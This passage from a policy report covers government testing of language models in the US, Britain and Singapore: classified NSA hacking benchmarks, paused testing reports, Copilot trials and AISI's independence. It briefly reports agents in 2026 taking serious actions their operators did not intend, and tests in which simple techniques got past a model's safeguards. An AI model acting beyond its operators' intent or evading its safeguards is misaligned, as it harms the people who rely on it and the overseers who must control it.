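The first clause requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST is not on that list, although it runs the centre with the most experience of testing these models for the government.

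The second clause creates a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. For example, a developer that plans to let selected banks use a model from 1 June could give government testers access from 2 May. The developer might release the model to the public weeks later, or not at all.

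Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers three days would still meet the terms. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. A month is long enough to run automated hacking tests many times, but probably not to run an uplift experiment with human volunteers.

The third clause rules out using the section to require licences, permits or advance clearance for AI models. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power station, the order would not authorise the agency to block the model's release, so it would have to persuade the developer or find another law. The White House stated on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

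Participation is voluntary, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to turn down an invitation from the NSA. The government is a large customer, and three months earlier the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its contract terms. A developer could not rely on the order in court either, because under its final section the order creates no enforceable rights.

The programme covers only hacking, and the order requires no tests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also doesn't measure most of what civilian agencies need to know. For example, a model far below the NSA's threshold could still give veterans wrong advice about their benefits.

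### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Officials were increasingly worried at the time that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

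The centre could continue testing and share its results inside the government. But the Journal found some disagreement within the administration. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected at the end of June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the full text. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that the government had to protect critical systems. He asked only that the centre keep its role and publish "to the extent possible".

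His case was mostly about competition. He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. This was a shrewd argument for an administration that cares about beating China, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know about the American models that federal agencies have bought.

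The centre resumed publication soon afterwards with a report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed six days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the centre's assessment of Z.ai's next model to 17 September. The table lists the main model reports from 2026.

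| Published | Model | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 | Well below the best models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

It is unclear whether the White House formally lifted its directive or simply allowed reports on Chinese models. The centre published test results for two named American models in late 2024 and seems to have published no equivalent report since the halt.

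### What a published hacking test looks like

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a government tester can disclose. It appeared a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model must turn each weakness into a working attack and earns credit for steps along the way. The last step is running code of the attacker's choice, which effectively means taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last step. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

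In the second test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how often. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. NIST mentions all of these limits, which makes the report more credible.

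The report also gives some information about American models, which it compares with Kimi K3. But the written findings mostly treat the best American models as a group, so a federal buyer could not use those findings to choose between Claude and ChatGPT.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline, but it did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the government would test, had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than voters or any smaller developer that might later want to take part.

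Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Five months after the order, the public could not check how the programme worked, who had joined it or whether the NSA had designated any models.

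### How much secrecy the programme needs

There are good reasons to keep part of this programme secret. The NSA may want to test models on software weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing them would help attackers. Test questions lose their value once they reach training data. A public threshold would also let a developer adjust a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service might learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model which company's weights are most worth stealing.

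These reasons apply to the questions, the threshold and some of the results, but they don't explain why the government should withhold an unclassified framework or the names of the companies taking part. Secrecy also protects little once a model is on sale, because anybody with an account can test it. ExploitBench is public, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own tests of GLM-5.3, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If the centre stays quiet about American models, buyers will have to rely more on companies that test their competitors.

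The one-sided publication is also a problem for the centre's reputation, because a tester that publishes mainly about foreign products will look like a promoter of domestic ones, even if every number is correct. The centre's reports on Chinese models do seem careful, and the Kimi K3 report even played down a competitor's hacking ability. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

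A sensible compromise would follow the centre's own practice with private benchmarks. The government could keep the questions secret but publish the framework, the participants, the number of models tested and a short summary for each model some weeks after its release. If a result was too dangerous to publish, the government could say so.

### Outside assessors for the classified tests

Publication would not help much if the classified tests were wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the NSA might clear a dangerous model, and the public would find out only after somebody used it.

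Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run organisations that work mainly for one government department under long contracts. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would name some of them as third-party assessors, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP.

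The proposal improves on FedRAMP in one respect. FedRAMP's assessors need vendors to hire them again, whereas the research centres would not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. The centres also have secure buildings and staff who already work on AI and cybersecurity. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, which could be a problem when the whole window is 30 days.

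She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would be easy, and there is little reason to object to it. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and a bank or power company currently cannot find out why the government chose its competitor.

However, the research centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones on Liu's list. The Institute for Defense Analyses' centre is an especially poor choice because the NSA is its main customer. Its experts could still catch technical errors, and might be franker in private than an NSA employee, but they would be checking the work of the organisation that renews their contract. GAO would be more independent of the NSA because it reports to Congress. It already reviews classified programmes, but has much less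 experience of testing models.

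## The United Kingdom: ministry trials and the AI Security Institute

British ministries have mostly tested whether LLMs save civil servants time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with its own researchers, tests whether frontier models could help people do serious harm. The two kinds of testing developed separately, but since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible both for AISI and for spreading AI through the civil service.

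### Two trials of the same assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an LLM assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government's main website and shared digital tools, organised a trial of it for 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that GDS allocated the licences in proportion to each department's staff numbers and collected all the data centrally.

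Participants reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, 82% would not want to go back to working without it, and participants rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10. If that estimate of time saved is accurate, 20,000 people would save about 8,700 hours a day, equal to the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff.

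The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 licences over the same three months and was much less enthusiastic. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that most users saved time, especially on written work, but that the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity. Some tasks, such as scheduling and generating images, took longer with Copilot. Staff made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

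| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Who took part | Staff across 12 departments and agencies | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Main evidence on time | Participants' own estimates | Diaries, interviews, usage data and observed exercises |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, losses on some |
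| Productivity | Inferred from time saved | No evidence of improvement |

The smaller evaluation used better methods, but it doesn't prove that Copilot is useless. Only about 300 participants agreed to let the Department for Business and Trade analyse their data. The department also says its evaluation had no counterfactual, meaning it didn't measure what the same staff would have achieved without Copilot. A control group of staff said they had noticed no improvement in the work of colleagues with Copilot. This is weak evidence, because a saving of 26 minutes a day is only about 6% of working time, and few people would notice if a colleague became 6% more productive.

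### Why saved time may not become extra work

An official who asks Copilot for a two-page briefing might get a draft in five minutes and report a saving of 35 minutes, because she thinks she would have needed 40 to write it herself. If she then spends 15 minutes correcting the draft and her director spends another 10 cutting the padding, the real saving is 10 minutes. Even that assumes her guess of 40 was right, and people are not very good at guessing how long a task they didn't do would have taken.

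The Department for Business and Trade found that staff did some tasks only because they had Copilot. For example, an official may spend ten minutes generating a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none. Even when staff do save time on a task, the department may not get more done overall. If a team drafts its advice faster but the minister still reads five submissions a night, the department makes no more decisions than before.

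A randomised trial could settle much of this. GDS could have offered Copilot to a random half of a large group of interested staff, made the others wait until January, and counted something concrete, such as letters answered, while markers who didn't know which letters involved Copilot scored their quality. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's output varies. If σ is half the average output and δ is 6% of it, each group needs about 1,100 people. The cross-government trial was easily large enough, but 300 people would have been too few to detect a 6% difference reliably.

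### Humphrey and GOV.UK Chat

Ministries also use tools that the government has built itself. The best known are a set called Humphrey, announced in January 2025 and named after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. One tool takes meeting notes, another searches parliamentary debates, and a third, Consult, sorts public responses to government consultations by theme.

In 2025 the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government described Consult's results in an earlier trial, on a Scottish consultation, as nearly identical to those of officials.

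Sorting replies by theme is a good use of an LLM, since the work is tedious and experts can check it. But close agreement with officials on the main themes does not measure how often the tool makes mistakes. If 12 of 2,000 people point out that a proposal conflicts with an existing law, a tool could miss all 12 and barely change the totals, although theirs may be the most useful replies.

GOV.UK Chat, a national counterpart to New York's MyCity chatbot, answers the public's questions using the government's website. GDS tested it with about 1,000 invited users and published the findings in January 2024. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and found a few cases of invented information. Some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the government's name.

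Neither percentage measures accuracy. A user who doesn't know the rules on sick pay cannot tell whether the chatbot has stated them correctly, and the users who trusted GOV.UK most were perhaps the least likely to check. GDS handled this better than New York did. It tested the chatbot on a small group, published the disappointing result, and in November 2024 began a larger but still limited trial with up to 15,000 business users.

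### Checks on the ministries

The main public check on ministries' own tools is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which a public body describes what a tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. This includes GOV.UK Chat, but generally not a chat assistant that only drafts emails.

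Departments were slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January. The committee warned that this put public trust at risk. It also worried about old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of digital skills.

The number of missing records is hard to estimate because nobody outside government has a full list of the tools. The National Audit Office, which audits spending for Parliament much as GAO does for Congress, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% of them, or about 32, had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. Some of those uses were probably outside the standard's scope. The survey also predates most of the growth in LLMs, so the number of tools must have risen a lot by 2025.

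Even a complete set of records would not guarantee independent scrutiny, because the ministry writes its own record and the standard does not require an independent test of the tool. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) listed a lack of transparency and the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain.

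### How AISI began and where it sits

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first of its kind, in November 2023 at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

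GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a government statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is reasonable for a small institute to prioritise the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon, but this choice means that AISI does not work on bias, one of the main risks of using LLMs in public services.

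AISI is well funded for a government tester. It has reported a budget of about £66 million a year, whereas Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts.

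The institute has always been part of a ministry. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The officials who want ministries to use more AI and the researchers who look for its dangers now answer to the same department.

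### How the institute tests models

AISI writes many of its tests with Inspect, a program it released in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers. The solver determines how the model works on each task, for example by giving a single reply or by acting as an agent with its own sealed-off computer. The scorer marks the result, using either a fixed rule or another model.

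A shared program lets another laboratory run the same test and see whether it gets the same result. If one tester gives a model ten attempts at a problem and another gives it one, they will report different abilities. Inspect records such settings, so researchers can find the difference. AISI can also share the program while keeping its most sensitive questions secret.

One of AISI's most important evaluations in 2026, published in April, was of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that prompted Trump's order on classified hacking tests. In the first part, the model had to break into small systems and find a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete a year earlier.

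In the second part, Mythos Preview attacked the simulated company network that British and American testers later used for Kimi K3. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 22, compared with step 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. AISI also acknowledged that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

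In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate how well models can hack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attempt counts as a failure if the model runs out of tokens halfway through an attack, although a criminal with more money could let it continue or start again. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, a tester who runs only one attempt will usually see it fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

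### What the trend figures show

AISI combines results from many models to estimate how fast their abilities are growing. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that by May 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to five months, counting from late 2024, and that the newest models were well above even that trend.

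A doubling time of five months rather than eight nearly doubles the growth factor over a year. If the doubling time is d months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.3 for five. If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of the year, by the end they could complete tasks of nearly three hours on the eight-month estimate and more than five hours on the five-month estimate.

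The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap between open-weight and closed models was six to ten months. The American centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but it combined several subjects in one score, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

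The shorter gap is probably the most practical finding in this work for a ministry that uses old software. It suggests that once a closed model can attack systems in a new way, the ministry has perhaps half a year to fix its own systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

### Getting a model before release

AISI has no legal right to test a model. Developers provide access voluntarily, sometimes before release, and can withdraw it. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, despite the promises companies had made at Bletchley Park. The MPs wanted the government to name developers that refused access.

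Access seems to have improved after that. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a few organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the public learns about access mainly when ministers or companies choose to mention it. An MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests.

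The biggest disruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to give new models to AISI until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

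The White House soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release.

The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but frontier developers release models so often that a few weeks can matter. It also showed that AISI needs the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies. More funding cannot remove this dependence, and a British law could only reduce it. Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a company under pressure from its own government might delay its British launch instead.

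### What happens after a refusal or a serious finding

If a developer refuses to give AISI early access to a model, AISI can wait until the model is on sale and test it like any other customer. It can test open-weight models as soon as they are released. Late testing is still useful, but by then criminals may also have access, and the testers may see only refusals from the developer's filters.

When AISI finds a fault, it can tell the developer, warn ministers or publish its findings. OpenAI reported in 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to fixes. This is how the system works when both sides cooperate. A developer has good reason to repair a flaw that is easy to fix, particularly before rivals or journalists find it.

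A flaw is harder to deal with when it would take three months to fix and the model launches next week. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in the British system, including no powers to demand access, no powers to restrict or halt a model, and no compulsory incident reporting.

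Narayan told Parliament in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported cases over the summer in which agents took serious actions their operators did not intend. In each case, someone had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. AISI deserves credit for reporting its own incident, but a tester that runs powerful agents can also cause harm, and a system without compulsory reporting relies on the tester's honesty as much as the developer's.

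### Working with other institutes

Several governments copied the British institute, and in November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed an international network of such institutes. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

The network's members run joint tests to find out why their results differ. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language, and an institute that works only in English would miss this. Members in Japan, Korea or Kenya can write the questions in their own languages and judge whether the answers make sense. The network spreads skills and methods, but it cannot order developers to do anything or give its members legal powers.

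The British government wants to turn some of this work into shared standards. Narayan announced in October that AISI would play a significant part in developing them, and Burnham has made AI a central subject of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### How independent AISI is

AISI is in a stronger position than a FedRAMP assessor in both independence and expertise. Developers do not pay AISI to assess their models and cannot replace it with a more lenient competitor. AISI also employs researchers who can design their own tests. An agency with less expertise would have to rely on developers to explain their results, or hire a company such as Scale AI that also sells services to developers.

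AISI still has close relations with developers. It has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. It also runs the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on keeping AI under control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the project's contributors. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from the same companies.

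Like its American counterpart, AISI could lose early access to models if it publishes harsh reports on them, though none of this shows that it has softened a finding.

Ministers have more direct control. They set AISI's budget and can change its focus, as Kyle did in 2025. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with work on public services and economic growth as well as security. She then gave up both full-time jobs and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Such links bring findings to the prime minister quickly, but they make it harder for AISI to contradict government policy in public.

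Parliament has had some trouble holding AISI to account. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away. De Zoete did give evidence on 13 October, alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

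A more encouraging example came in November, when AISI wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to senior MPs the day after it arrived and published it that afternoon (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). However, the letter supported an announcement he was already making, so a warning from AISI that a product the government had just bought was unsafe would be a better test of its independence.

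### Proposals for a legal basis

Ministers have discussed putting AISI into law for years. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government earlier promised to place it on a "statutory footing" and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would make companies' voluntary promises binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day.

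The government then became more cautious. In April 2026, when asked about compulsory independent assessments, Narayan (2026) repeated in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain should regulate most AI where people use it and that AISI's role was to build up evidence. His tone changed again after the summer's incidents. In September Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety when the MPs' committee reported on 18 November. Burnham set out principles for AI at the end of that month.

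AISI needs both arm's-length status and a right of access to models. Arm's-length status would make it harder for a minister to suppress a report, but it would not get AISI any more models to test. A right of access would help with that, but on its own would leave ministers in control of the results.

A reasonable objection to making AISI a regulator is that engineers may speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can fine their company. The committee itself credits voluntary cooperation for much of AISI's work. Parliament could address this by leaving AISI to test and giving a separate regulator the power to punish or halt developers. Developers would probably still be somewhat less frank, since AISI's reports would have consequences, but frankness that depends on there being no consequences is of limited value.

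### Whether the results reach ministries

If the Department for Work and Pensions wanted an LLM to summarise letters from people claiming disability benefits, it would learn little about the accuracy of the summaries from AISI's hacking results or the Copilot trials. The department would have to test the summaries itself or hire one of the private assurance firms that the government is trying to encourage.

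Some of AISI's work would be useful to a buyer. If the department wants an agent to open claimants' attachments and update their records, it needs to know how easily hidden instructions can hijack the model and how often the model goes beyond what it was asked to do. AISI studies both problems and may have tested the same model months before the department signs a contract.

No published rule seems to require ministries to ask AISI about a model before buying it, or AISI to warn ministries that already use it. Officials may well share results privately. The United States has a formal agreement under which its testing centre helps GSA evaluate models for other agencies, but Britain has announced nothing similar. Since the Cabinet Office runs both testing and adoption, it could now fairly easily have AISI write a short summary for every model in wide use across government and update it when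 the developer changes the model.

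## Britain and Singapore: building a market of private testers

A British ministry that wants an outsider to check its chatbot's answers will usually have to hire a private firm, because AISI concentrates on the dangers of frontier models. The governments of Britain and Singapore both want private firms to do most of this everyday testing and are looking for ways to help buyers tell good testers from bad ones. Britain has started by defining the skills individual testers need. Singapore started by arranging tests of real products and announced its first accredited testing firms in October 2026.

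### The British market and its four obstacles

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out Britain's plan in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ten months before the government broke up the department. DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thinks that contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain overcomes the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. But DSIT says third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market, so a ministry looking for an outside tester probably has far fewer than 524 to choose from.

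DSIT named four obstacles: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. Buyers have little information for judging quality. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm.

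Good testers are hard to recruit, since one job may require knowledge of machine learning, law and the client's field. Firms mostly train their auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.

Testers also struggle to get information from their clients. Some jobs need only documents, while others need access to the model's inner workings. Clients may refuse because the material is confidential, or because they don't know what a tester needs and fear handing over too much. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have tried one technical remedy, a secure computing environment for evaluating a system without exposing private material. Restricted access affects the tester's independence as well as the quality of the test, because a client who decides what the tester sees can influence the findings without asking for a lenient report.

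Finally, testing methods have to keep up with the models, but outside firms rarely see how developers build those models, and investors have little reason to fund research into new methods.

### Why Britain chose to certify people first

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. One was to certify particular methods, such as a procedure for checking a model for bias. It rejected this for now because certification is slow and expensive and could lock in methods that testers are still improving. Under a similar scheme for cybersecurity products, approval took six months to a year on average.

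DSIT could also have supported UKAS accreditation for the firms, but it thought their services varied too much for one set of requirements and there were too few technical standards to judge them against. UKAS is already running a pilot for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A company can meet that standard and still run a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

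DSIT therefore preferred to certify or register individuals. It gave the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out what a competent security professional should know. AI auditors would probably come first, since auditing is one of the more mature parts of the field. DSIT did not want a regulated profession immediately, because there is no agreement yet on the skills it would require.

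Certifying individual auditors is a sensible way to improve competence but a weaker way to protect independence. Suppose a certified auditor finds that a council's chatbot misstates the rules on eviction, and her manager asks her to move the finding to an appendix. The planned code of ethics would give her grounds to refuse, but it is voluntary, so the manager could give the report to a colleague who has not signed the code. An accreditor could examine the firm's contracts and how it handles such disputes, which an individual's certificate does not cover.

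### What Britain had delivered by late 2026

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government announced a consortium to develop the profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, including a code of ethics, a process for registering testers, a skills framework and requirements on access to information. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code and the skills framework as still under way.

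The trade association techUK runs the consortium's industry group. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it promised to represent the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". These companies are the testers' clients and know what information they can realistically share, but they would also benefit from undemanding rules. BSI has an interest too, because it already sells a service that tests algorithms. The Ada Lovelace Institute is therefore a valuable member. It studied the field in *Going pro?* (2025), and Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports the institute's view that market incentives can replace regulation here only if organisations agree on shared definitions and practices.

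The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with applications opening in spring 2026, but it is less clear what has happened to the money. In January, DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract with NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement for four years. DSIT awarded the contract without competition because it saw no reasonable alternative to NPL, according to the contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, called the centre a central pillar of the fund.

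If the contract uses the fund's money, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else, unless NPL passes some on. It might, since *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL's programme for an event on 10 November, mentions "future funding and support opportunities". But the notice does not name the fund, so the contract's money may be separate. In late September, techUK was still describing the fund as opening for applications.

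The centre could be useful. Two firms may test the same chatbot and report different failure rates because one counts an incomplete answer as a failure and the other doesn't. NPL plans to develop methods for defining what a test measures and estimating how uncertain its result is. The contract requires at least three research outputs a year, which is a modest target for the price.

Ministers justify all this mainly as a way to get more people using AI. Narayan, the AI minister, said that if Britons are to benefit from AI, "they need to be able to trust it". But in May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current assurance methods work in the British public sector, and warned that many depend on organisations assessing themselves, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Better-trained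 testers will not change that unless departments hire them, which the roadmap does not require.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. Some participants chose their own partners, and the foundation matched the others.

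According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application in the pilot had to be in use or moving toward use, and an outside party had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The deployers decided which risks mattered most. Fifteen of the 17 tests covered inaccurate or incomplete answers, and nine covered breaches of rules that apply to the particular use.

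Several of the applications belonged to public bodies. They included a health chatbot, an assistant for staff at the government's public safety technology agency, and a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital.

### Testing a hospital's summaries

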